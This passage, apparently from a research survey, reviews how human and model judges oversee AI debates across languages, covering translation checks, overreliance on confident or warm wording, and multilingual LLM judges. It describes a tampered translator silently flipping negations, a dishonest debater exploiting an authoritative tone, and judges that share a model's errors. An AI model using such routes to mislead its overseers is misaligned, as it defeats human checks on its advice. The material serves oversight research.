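Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Half of the 20 translations needed correction. Participants were right 72% of the time when they saw a translation back into English, 77% when they saw a table of questions answered from both the original and the back-translation, and 65% when a program highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish. They were generally better at approving good translations than at spotting bad ones.

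These participants could read the original, but a nurse who reads only Hausa can't compare two English texts. Ki, Duh and Carpuat acknowledge that back-translation wouldn't suit readers of the target language.

Each debater could instead read a back-translation of its own argument and object if the meaning had changed. The debater has the original to compare against and an incentive to report errors, but it might also use an objection to rewrite a losing argument. To prevent this, the system could restrict objections to differences between the back-translation and the original English. This check would add at least one more translation and a further turn for each side, and nobody seems to have tested it.

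#### Bilingual checkers

A clinician who reads both languages is the most direct safeguard, but this approach is labor-intensive. Chen and colleagues needed 23 physicians and medical experts, and two years, to build a test with 1,000 examples in each of nine languages. Experts can also disagree. The two who rated Yoruba translations for *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* agreed on whether a translation's accuracy was poor, middling or good only 53% of the time.

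US rules require human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential. A clinic in Nigeria may only need someone to check the few sentences the debate depends on and any rare technical terms. If a bilingual clinician has time to check the whole debate, it might be better for them to judge it in English instead.

#### Keeping the original beside the translation

The easiest safeguard is to print each quotation in English beside the Hausa. Even a nurse who reads little English can compare numbers, units and drug names. Some terms may also be clearer in English. A Thai clinician told Chen and colleagues that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, and that spelling long chemical names in Thai letters can make them harder to recognise.

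*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a study of Bengali documents about cancer treatment, found that people with a bilingual consent form were more likely to understand the purpose of the treatment. In another part of the study, only 16% of participants understood this purpose after reading a translated booklet, with professional and machine translations counted together. An accurate translation can still leave the reader confused. Showing the English also makes the page longer, and it won't help the nurse notice that the translation dropped an "if" or "probably" unless they know some English.

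### An unsupervised participant

The translator chooses every word the nurse reads, but unlike the debaters, it has no opponent to expose its mistakes. It might make one side's argument clearer than the other's, or "correct" a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. If it is the same model as the debaters, it may share their false beliefs and remove the only sentence that challenges those beliefs.

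Content filters can also block translations. In Anyaegbuna and colleagues' study, they blocked only two of the 704 translations, probably because of words for body parts or diseases. But a debate about an overdose might trigger such a filter more often than a patient leaflet does.

A faulty or tampered translator could do more damage while still producing good Hausa. Nguyen and colleagues studied how models represent negation by changing the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B as it translated short English sentences into Vietnamese. They could add a negative in 99% of cases and remove one in 95%, leaving the rest of the content largely unchanged. If a translator made such a change in a debate, the nurse would see an ordinary sentence and blame the debater for the error.

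Simple precautions include using a translator from a different developer than the debaters and hiding from it which side wrote each passage. The system should also keep the English transcript, so that someone can later find out whether a wrong verdict came from the debate or the translation.

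## How human judges read and trust model arguments in different languages

Even when a critic is right and the translation is accurate, the nurse must decide whether to believe the argument. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance and dismissing correct advice underreliance. The nurse over-relies by giving three tablets because a model argued persuasively for three, and under-relies by still giving three after a critic correctly explains why the dose is two.

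Reducing overreliance on a model can increase underreliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a model's advice. The researchers tried three ways of making people more careful, including adding a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain passages. These reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

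A useful measure is therefore the share of right advice that a judge follows minus the share of wrong advice that the judge follows, or v − f in the earlier formula for the nurse's accuracy. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, call this "calibrated trust". The measure is zero for a judge who accepts all advice and for one who rejects all of it.

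Which error people make depends partly on how much they already trust the model. In an experiment with science questions, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found an underreliance rate of 65.1% when trust was low and an overreliance rate of 56.4% when trust was high. Underreliance fell to 44.4% when the model argued for its answer in the low-trust cases, and overreliance fell to 42.4% when it argued against its answer in the high-trust cases. A debate always includes a counterargument, so it might help an overly trusting nurse in the same way.

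### When the judge can only go by the wording

People who can't check an answer are often poor at telling whether it is right. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, giving correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. A judge who can't check an answer may go by how sure the model sounds.

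In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how the certainty expressed in a model's English replies affects whether people rely on them. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". People chose to rely on the reply about 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and nearly as often when it was a plain statement like "The answer is...". When the reply sounded unsure, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

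A model's confident wording is not a reliable sign that it is right. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to say how certain they were, 47% of the confident answers were wrong. In a further experiment, people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the model had been right. Five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds lowered their scores, and the scores stayed lower even after the model's wording became reliable again.

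### Confidence in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended this work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, whose speakers express doubt in different ways. Earlier linguistic research found that Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think" or "maybe" by default, while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty.

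#### How sure the models sounded

Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, three times each. Each prompt included ten worked examples, five expressing certainty and five expressing doubt, with phrases suggested by ten speakers of the language. Three annotators per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, with 1–2 counted as weak, 3–5 as moderate and 6–7 as strong. Classifiers trained on these ratings scored the Llama answers.

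GPT-4o mostly followed the habits that linguists had described. It used strong expressions in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers, and weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers. But its strong answers were wrong more often in each of the other four languages than in English.

The researchers call the share of confident answers that are wrong the "overconfidence rate". They calculate the "overreliance risk", the chance that a person relies on a confident answer and is misled, by multiplying this rate by the share of confident answers that people rely on.

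| | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18% |
| Strong Llama 3.1 8B answers that were wrong | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% | – |
| Strong answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% | not tested |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% | – |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% | – |

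For the small Llama model, the overconfidence rate mostly reflects how often the model is wrong. In German it got 77% of all questions wrong and 77% of the ones it answered confidently, so a German reader could not use its confident wording to judge whether an answer was right. GPT-4o's wording was somewhat informative, since its confident answers were slightly more accurate than the others.

GPT-4o expressed its certainty in the requested format in 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin answers, but 89% of its French answers. Rathi and colleagues excluded the other answers, so GPT-4o's scores are based on a different selection of answers in each language.

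#### How people responded

For the reliance study, Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. All said they were at least advanced in that second language. Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the two languages randomized. As in the 2024 study, they saw only the start of the model's reply and chose either to use its answer or to look the answer up later.

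The clearest difference was in Japanese, where participants relied more on weak, moderate and strong expressions of certainty than they did on similar ones in English. French and German differed less from English, though participants relied slightly less on plain statements in both languages and less on strong expressions in German. More hedging by a model in Japanese may therefore not make readers more careful, because they seem to treat some hedges as ordinary politeness.

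GPT-4o's overreliance risk was almost 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. More of that difference came from the model than from readers, since its strong answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese, while people relied on strong answers 1.19 times as often. The risk applies only to strong answers, which made up at most 41% of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese.

#### What is missing

Rathi and colleagues tested no low-resource language, and they dropped Mandarin from the reliance study because the models produced too few weak expressions in it. The models date from 2024, but newer small models can still sound too sure. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B handled over 90% of test stories correctly in Chinese and Italian when the story called for certainty, but only 44% in Chinese and 64% in Italian when it called for uncertainty.

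Nobody seems to have measured how Hausa speakers respond to a model's expressions of doubt, and their response could affect who wins a debate. Suppose the honest debater writes that the dose is "probably two", while the other writes that it is "certainly three". If Hausa readers take "probably" as a real sign of doubt, the honest debater will be at a disadvantage for admitting uncertainty. If they take it as politeness, it will hurt the honest debater less, but readers will also miss the warning when a debater really is unsure. So even a translation that keeps every expression of doubt can change how those expressions affect the judge.

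A debate also gives the judge reasons, which the participants in these experiments never saw. Reasons don't necessarily solve the problem, though. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect.

### Persuasion in Hebrew

Models can change people's minds outside English too. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) tested this in an experiment run entirely in Hebrew with 200 participants. It asked five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Each participant answered, heard from either a person or GPT-4, and answered again. Half chatted with their partner on the messaging app Telegram, and half read one paragraph per question.

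| Partner | Answers changed after a chat | Answers changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4 | 19.2% | 18.4% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, even though participants knew whether their partner was a model. In all four groups except the one that read GPT-4's paragraphs, people also became more confident, whether or not they had changed their answers.

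The experiment had no group that answered twice without hearing arguments, so some participants may have changed their answers even without them. But participants generally changed their answers more often after disagreeing with their partner than after agreeing, which suggests the arguments had some effect.

This setup resembles consultancy more than debate, because each participant heard one partner and no opponent. The questions also had no correct answers, so the changes can't count as overreliance. Still, GPT-4 wrote Hebrew well enough to persuade about as often as a person did, which weakens the hope that a model will mislead less in a less common language. A small model writing in Hausa might be less persuasive. The study also had no English group, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was less persuasive in Hebrew than in English.

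### Trust carried from one language to another

A nurse who reads both Hausa and English may not judge a model separately in each language. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked 32 bilingual writers to write an English and a Spanish advertisement for the wildlife charity WWF with help from Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the writers started with English and half with Spanish. The model followed instructions better in English.

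Writers who started in English asked the model to draft English text 28 times, while those who had already used it in Spanish asked 10 times, although the English assistant was the same. Biswas and colleagues conclude that writers applied their experience of the weaker Spanish assistant to the English one. Writers who started in English also used the Spanish assistant more than those who started in Spanish.

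The writers who started in English used the drafting tool more in both languages, which suggests that first impressions matter. But each group had only 16 people, so the English-first group may have happened to include people who were keener on the tool.

The difference in use didn't affect how persuasive the advertisements were. Another 720 people each received £1.50 and could give part of it to WWF after reading an advertisement, and they gave about the same amount whichever language the writer had started in. Readers couldn't tell which texts a model had helped to write, but their beliefs about who had written a text still seemed to affect how much they gave. Spanish-speaking women who thought a model had written the text gave £0.73 on average, compared with £0.94 for those who thought a person had.

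A few clumsy Hausa answers could lead the nurse to rely too little on good English ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, participants' trust dropped by 1.42 points when they learned that an answer was wrong and rose by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. The nurse could also make the opposite mistake and trust the model too much in Hausa after getting good answers from it in English. Biswas and colleagues note that a larger gap in quality could either strengthen this carry-over between languages or make people more likely to treat the languages separately.

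### Warmth, politeness and authority

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Claude is friendlier in some languages than in others. The reports, including Tran's (2026) *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, drew on *Claude's values across models and languages*, a study by Anthropic. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai. It had Claude label the values each reply expressed, then adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

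Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour, polite language and praise for people's ideas. In English and Russian they leaned most towards rigour, and Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence, all of which a critic needs to do. If Claude varied in the same way when acting as a critic, it might object to the same wrong dose less clearly in Hindi than in Russian.

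Anthropic didn't test this or measure any effect on users. The conversations involved subjective requests, such as feedback on a business plan, and the four scales Anthropic used capture only 15% of the variation in the values expressed.

#### Does a friendly tone change verdicts?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested chatbot warmth directly but did not compare languages. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis and called each question amazing. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and participants could search the web.

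Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answer, after adjusting for other factors, but it had no significant effect on how often they chose the right one. Both can be true because each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. The statistical evidence for the effect on agreement wasn't especially strong (p = 0.03), and it was one of several effects the researchers tested.

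Web access didn't protect everyone, since 63 of the 199 participants visited no ordinary websites for any of the six questions. Another 82 visited them for all six. Checking seemed to depend on habit rather than on how doubtful a particular answer looked.

Wadhwa and colleagues found a much larger effect in Hindi. They showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, mocked-up chatbot messages and asked whether they would follow the advice, half of which was wrong. The messages gave the same advice in four voices. One was neutral, one described what most local health workers do, one told of a fellow health worker's experience, and one spoke for the state health department. Each pair of figures below gives the result for routine questions first, then for situations where official advice clashed with local realities, such as a family resisting a hospital birth.

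| Voice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% / 86% | 56% / 53% | 26 / 32 |
| Most local health workers | 87% / 71% | 57% / 80% | 30 / −9 |
| A fellow health worker | 75% / 94% | 90% / 100% | −15 / −6 |
| Health department | 90% / 89% | 9% / 7% | 81 / 82 |

The workers liked the fellow health worker's voice best, choosing it in 53 of 61 comparisons, and liked the health department's least. Yet they followed almost all of the wrong advice given in the voice they preferred. Some said its friendliness felt like a colleague agreeing with them, while the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training.

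The percentages imply that the workers followed 34 of 36 wrong messages from the fellow worker and 2 of 25 from the health department. These numbers are small, but if the rates held and 70% of a chatbot's advice were right, the workers would make the right decision about 62% of the time with the fellow worker's voice and 90% with the health department's.

The way a model presents its advice can change people's verdicts, but this study doesn't isolate the effect of warmth because the voices also named different sources. The workers had learned the health department's rules in training, which may be why they noticed when a message got those rules wrong. A nurse without the dosing chart has less to check the advice against. If a dishonest debater claimed to quote the national guidelines, its official tone might make a wrong dose more convincing.

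### Judging in a second language

Many judges would read debates in English, their second language. No experiment seems to have scored people's verdicts on model debates in both their first and second languages. Carro and colleagues allowed only native English speakers to take part in their study of 507 judgments.

The closest evidence is from Rathi and colleagues, whose bilingual participants relied on 66% of the confident English replies, compared with about 90% in the earlier English study. This difference doesn't establish that people are more careful in a second language, because the two studies used different phrases and participants, and English may have been the first language of some bilingual participants.

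The comparison between Japanese and English is more useful because the same people responded differently in the two languages. It suggests that a nurse's habits when reading Hausa may not carry over to English. But the task couldn't show which language led to better decisions, because participants never saw an answer. It also didn't test the skills a debate requires, such as following a long refutation or noticing the word "unless".

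### Finding, paying and training judges

Judges are easiest to find in languages that already have the most research. Rathi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid $16 an hour. They found few participants even for Mandarin, despite its many speakers, and received so many automated submissions for it that they asked annotators to write a sentence by hand. Biswas and colleagues chose Spanish partly because bilingual writers in most other languages are very hard to recruit on Prolific.

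Wadhwa and colleagues instead worked with Khushi Baby, an organisation that had trained local health workers for more than a decade. Its staff checked the wording and the medical content. One researcher met each participant separately near where they worked, because quieter people had stayed silent in a pilot's group sessions. The sessions took about 55 minutes each and 56 hours in total, over two weeks.

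This approach would suit Hausa-speaking nurses better than an online platform. At $16 an hour, paying 61 of them for such sessions would cost about $900. It would be harder to arrange travel, find a researcher who speaks Hausa, and free the nurses from patient care. The workers in Rajasthan received no payment for the study, though Khushi Baby gave them financial support for a separate project. Each worker made only four decisions about whether to follow advice. Because decisions by the same person tend to be similar, the researchers estimated that the 244 decisions provided only as much information as 140 to 190 independent ones.

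#### Agreement between a few annotators

Researchers also need people to label the material, for example to decide whether a Hausa phrase sounds certain. Rathi and colleagues first had 15 candidates per language rate 15 phrases, kept the six who best matched the researchers' own ratings, and then chose three. They measured the three annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

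κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.45 in English to 0.26 in Mandarin. A low κ can come from uneven use of the categories rather than careless work. If annotators agree 75% of the time and use three categories equally often, chance agreement is 33% and κ is 0.63. If they still agree 75% of the time but 80% of the labels are "strong", 15% "moderate" and 5% "weak", chance agreement is 66.5% and κ falls to 0.25. This may have happened in Mandarin, where the researchers suspect that the shortage of weak expressions lowered κ.

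With only two or three Hausa annotators, one person's habits can decide many labels, so a study should publish the individual ratings as well as the majority verdict. High agreement doesn't show that the annotators are right, because three nurses who all trust confident wording will agree with one another and make the same mistakes. Testing them on answers that a pharmacist has already checked would reveal these mistakes, as long as the test included both right and wrong answers.

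Training might help judges too. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and no less accurate when it was right. But the researchers didn't train anyone, so those people may have differed in other ways. A trial in Hausa could give some nurses practice with feedback before they judge debates, then compare both kinds of error with those of nurses who had none.

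## Language models as judges in low-resource languages

Developers who can't find enough Hausa-speaking nurses to judge debates can use a language model instead. A model judge is cheap and fast, and training can require far more verdicts than people have time to give. For example, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected about 1.07 million scores from four automated judges in 27 languages. At one minute per score, one person would need about nine years of full-time work to give that many.

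Someone who reads Hausa still has to check whether an automated judge's verdicts are right. So automated judges are most tempting, and hardest to check, in the languages with the fewest human judges. Even in English, debate made some automated judges more accurate and others less accurate.

### How to tell whether a judge is reliable

The most direct test of a judge compares its verdicts with people's. If the verdicts are "right" or "wrong", researchers can count how often the two agree. If they are scores from 1 to 5, researchers usually report a correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise and fall exactly in line with people's and 0 when there is no such pattern. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do still has a correlation of 1.

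Raw agreement can also mislead. Suppose a pharmacist and an automated judge each check 100 Hausa answers about doses. The pharmacist approves 90 and rejects 10. The judge approves 82 of the 90 and rejects 3 of the 10, so the two agree on 85%. But the judge approves 89 answers in total, and if it had picked those 89 at random, the two would still agree on about

0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 81.2%

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as Fleiss' kappa but for two raters, is then

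κ = (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.20

The agreement is high mainly because most of the answers are right. The judge missed seven of the ten wrong doses, and a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the pharmacist even more often:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers approved | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 3 of 10 | 82 of 90 | 85% | 0.20 |
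| A judge that approves everything | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0 |
| A better judge, on a balanced test | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 85% | 0.70 |

But uneven labels can also make kappa misleadingly low, which may have happened with the Mandarin annotators. Mehrabi and colleagues found this problem in their own data. A study should therefore also report how many wrong answers the judge caught.

Researchers can test a judge's stability without knowing the right answers by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, the wording of the prompt or the language, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge the same content in different languages, 25 in total. Agreement between languages was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and was worst in low-resource languages. On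 mathematics answers, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English ones about as often as expected by chance. Larger models and models trained for many languages weren't reliably more consistent.

The figure of 0.3 probably understates the judges' performance, because every answer in the test was correct. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the reading-comprehension answers, yet its kappa was 0.14 because its few mistakes fell on different questions in different languages. The test also doesn't measure how often these judges accept a wrong answer, which is more dangerous in a clinic than rejecting a correct one.

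### What researchers check, and what they skip

For *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research. They found 650 papers that mentioned automated judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did neither. Three of those eight covered low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o to score Nepali text, another used three commercial models to score answers in Yoruba, and the third treated GPT-4o's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba.

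Some of the 23 papers that did check checked only part of what they used. One built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such a check is least needed.

GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, and 15 papers used only one family of models. The only languages from sub-Saharan Africa were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, so none tested a judge in Hausa. The search could have missed some papers because it looked for general terms such as "low-resource" in titles and abstracts, not for the names of languages.

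Where researchers did compare judges with people, the results were often poor, as in some of the official safety tests. Doğruöz and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, in which kappa between GPT-4 and people averaged 0.49 for comparing two answers and 0.31 for scoring one at a time. Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia. In another 2024 study, Devine had GPT-4 rank the same answers five times in shuffled order, and only 8.4% of its top-ranked answers kept their place in all five rankings.

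Doğruöz and colleagues make four recommendations:

- check the judge in each language in which it will work
- have people judge at least a sample of the data, and record their language skills and subject knowledge
- use an automated judge only when no existing measure works as well
- test its grasp of local culture and specialist fields such as medicine, as well as its command of the language

The third recommendation suits the clinic. If someone has the dosing chart, a simple program can check the number of tablets for a given weight, so no model has to judge it.

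### How much accuracy judges lose

*Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models as judges in seven languages. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the reference scores for four of the models.

| Judge | English | Hindi | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
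| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The two commercial models lost little correlation outside English, while the small Llama model, already the weakest in English, lost about a third of its correlation in Bengali and Telugu. An offline clinic would probably have to use a judge of about that size.

Giving the judges a reference answer usually made them worse. Gemini's correlation in Telugu, for example, fell from 0.67 to 0.47. The tasks had many possible good answers, so the result doesn't mean that a judge would do worse with a dosing chart.

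It is also hard to predict whether a judge will be too generous or too strict. According to Doğruöz and colleagues, a 2024 study found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, most clearly in lower-resource languages and languages with non-Latin scripts. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers of ten African languages and found that the native speakers mostly gave higher scores. This means nobody could safely correct a model's scores for Hausa text by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

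### A judge that explains itself in English

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained open multilingual judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the new training examples, including answers that deserved each score from 1 to 5 and feedback explaining the score. In a test that asked judges to choose the better of two answers in up to 18 languages, the largest judge was right 77% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 68% for the model it was built on.

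Examples written directly in French, Portuguese and Chinese generally worked better than translated ones. That could be a problem for Hausa, where translating English examples is the easiest way to get training data.

M-Prometheus gives its feedback in English by default, even when judging answers in other languages. It can write feedback in other languages if asked, but Pombal and colleagues tested only the verdicts it gave when doing so, not the feedback itself, and training on translated feedback gave poor results. A Hausa-speaking nurse who disagreed with the judge's rejection of a dose would need more than the verdict, but would get an explanation in English, or one of unknown quality in Hausa.

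### Training a judge for Basque

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, looked for the best way to build a judge for a language with little data. They trained their judges on 100,000 translated examples and tested them in English, Spanish and Basque, which is unrelated to the other two.

On a test similar to the training data, several choices helped in Basque:

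- **Languages in training:** using all three languages instead of only Basque raised the average correlation from 0.72 to 0.77. Spanish gained slightly, but English lost about five points.
- **Starting model:** Latxa, a version of Llama already adapted to Basque, reached 0.76 after training on English examples. An ordinary Llama model trained on Basque translations reached 0.72.
- **Instructions:** judges did better when the scoring instructions stayed in English and only the task and the answer were in the other language.

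Size mattered little once the judges had this training. In Basque, the 8-billion-parameter Latxa reached 0.81 and the 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 without special training. If the same were true in Hausa, a clinic could run a good judge on fairly cheap hardware.

But GPT-4o had written the answers in this test, each to fit a particular score, and the judges had trained on answers made in much the same way. Zubiaga and colleagues used a second test with human scores. The table gives the Basque correlations for both tests.

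| Judge | Answers that GPT-4o wrote to fit a score | Answers that people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B, no extra training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained as a judge | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The extra training made the large Latxa model better on the first test and worse on the second. It became slightly better at judging whether answers were concise and readable but worse at judging whether they were factual and logical, and it gave the top score more and more often. The smaller version improved on both tests but reached only 0.31 on the second. Bad translations could explain some of the low scores, because the people had scored the English originals and the Basque versions were machine translated. But GPT-5.2 did much better with the same translations.

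Chang and colleagues' figures come from the same family of GPT-4o answers as the first test, so they may also be too optimistic.

### The best prompt depends on the judge

English instructions don't work best for every judge, although they did in the first Basque test. Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting four open models. They mostly had the models score human-written reference answers, which should all have received high scores. In a separate test, the models scored human-rated machine translations into 11 African languages, including Hausa.

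The first column of figures below shows the change in the average Hausa score, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the instructions were in Hausa instead of English. The other two columns show correlations with human ratings across the African languages.

| Judge | Change in Hausa score | Correlation, English instructions | Correlation, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −1.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
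| Gemma 3 27B | +1.19 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.19 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Translated instructions lowered Aya's scores and its agreement with people, but raised Gemma's scores and gave it the best correlation in the table. An average over the four judges would hide most of this difference. Gemma's scores rose partly because they were unusually low with the basic English prompt. A poor translation could also explain why Aya's scores fell, since native speakers had checked the prompts in only some of the languages.

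Across all the scores, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation, the choice of prompt 1.2%, and particular combinations of the two another 5.6%. The judges also disagreed about which prompts gave high scores. The correlation between their rankings of the prompts averaged 0.46 for translations in high-resource languages but only 0.04 in low-resource languages, so how well a prompt works for one Hausa judge hardly predicts how well it will work for another.

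Telling the judge to act as a professional evaluator gave the best agreement with people overall, though two of the three tests were in English. Even the best correlation for the African languages was below 0.5, which is too low to trust any single verdict from the judge.

### One mistake in several places

Suppose a model learned the wrong weight band from an outdated web page and tells the nurse to give three tablets when the correct dose is two. The critic, the translator and the judge are copies of the same model, so they all learned from the same page. The critic agrees with the wrong dose, the translation accurately repeats it and the judge approves the answer.

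The same thing can happen, to a lesser degree, with different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

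Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in written answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the paper's measure of similarity is zero when models are only as alike as their accuracy predicts. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B to be 67% correct. But on a multiple-choice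 version of the test, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model answers 1,000 questions about doses and gets 300 wrong. A judge approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. In the table's second row, the judge shares the model's error on half of the wrong answers and approves all of them. The last two rows add a second judge, and an answer passes only if both approve it.

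| Judges | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no shared beliefs | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| One judge, shares half of the mistakes | 630 | 180 | 78% |
| Plus a second judge with none of those beliefs | 567 | 36 | 94% |
| Plus a second judge with 60% of those beliefs | 567 | 108 | 84% |

Before judging, 70% of the answers are right. The judge that shares the model's mistakes rejects 40% of the wrong answers, but only 78% of the answers it approves are right. A debate between copies of the model would be unlikely to expose the wrong answers that this judge approves.

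### Would different judges help?

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another developer. The findings of Kim and Goel give this some support, since models from the same company share more errors and judges favour models like themselves. It also fits Carro and colleagues' finding that panels of different models corrected their mistakes more often than panels of copies did.

Judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built for scoring. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and the general models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human labellers sometimes disagreed with each other.

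Fu and Liu took a majority vote among three open models, and its verdicts were usually much more consistent across languages than those of the worst model. They were more consistent than the best model's on only two of five tests with yes-or-no verdicts. Voting is therefore a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which judge is best in Hausa, but greater consistency doesn't show that the verdicts are more accurate.

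*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) instead asks a single judge for its verdict in several languages. On a test of cause and effect, a small Qwen model was right 58.6% of the time in one language and 49.0% of the time by majority vote across languages. When the model was shown its conflicting verdicts and the reasons for them before deciding again, it was right 63.4% of the time. The method also helped stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gains were largest in low-resource languages. But it can't correct an error that the judge makes in every language, because it relies on disagreement between the verdicts.

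Tuning a judge for a language can improve how well it reads that language, as the first Basque test suggests, but it doesn't make the judge independent of other models. M-Prometheus is a Qwen model, but it was trained on examples written by Claude and GPT-4, so it may share some of their mistakes.

Kim and Goel both used English questions, and nobody seems to have measured how often models share errors in Hausa. They could share fewer errors there, since less accurate models shared fewer errors in English. But they could share more if most of them learned Hausa from the same few websites and translations.

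### Training a model on a judge's verdicts

A bad verdict affects more people when a developer uses it in training than when a nurse relies on it for one patient. Training on the verdict rewards the model for the wrong answer, which makes the model more likely to repeat that answer to everyone.

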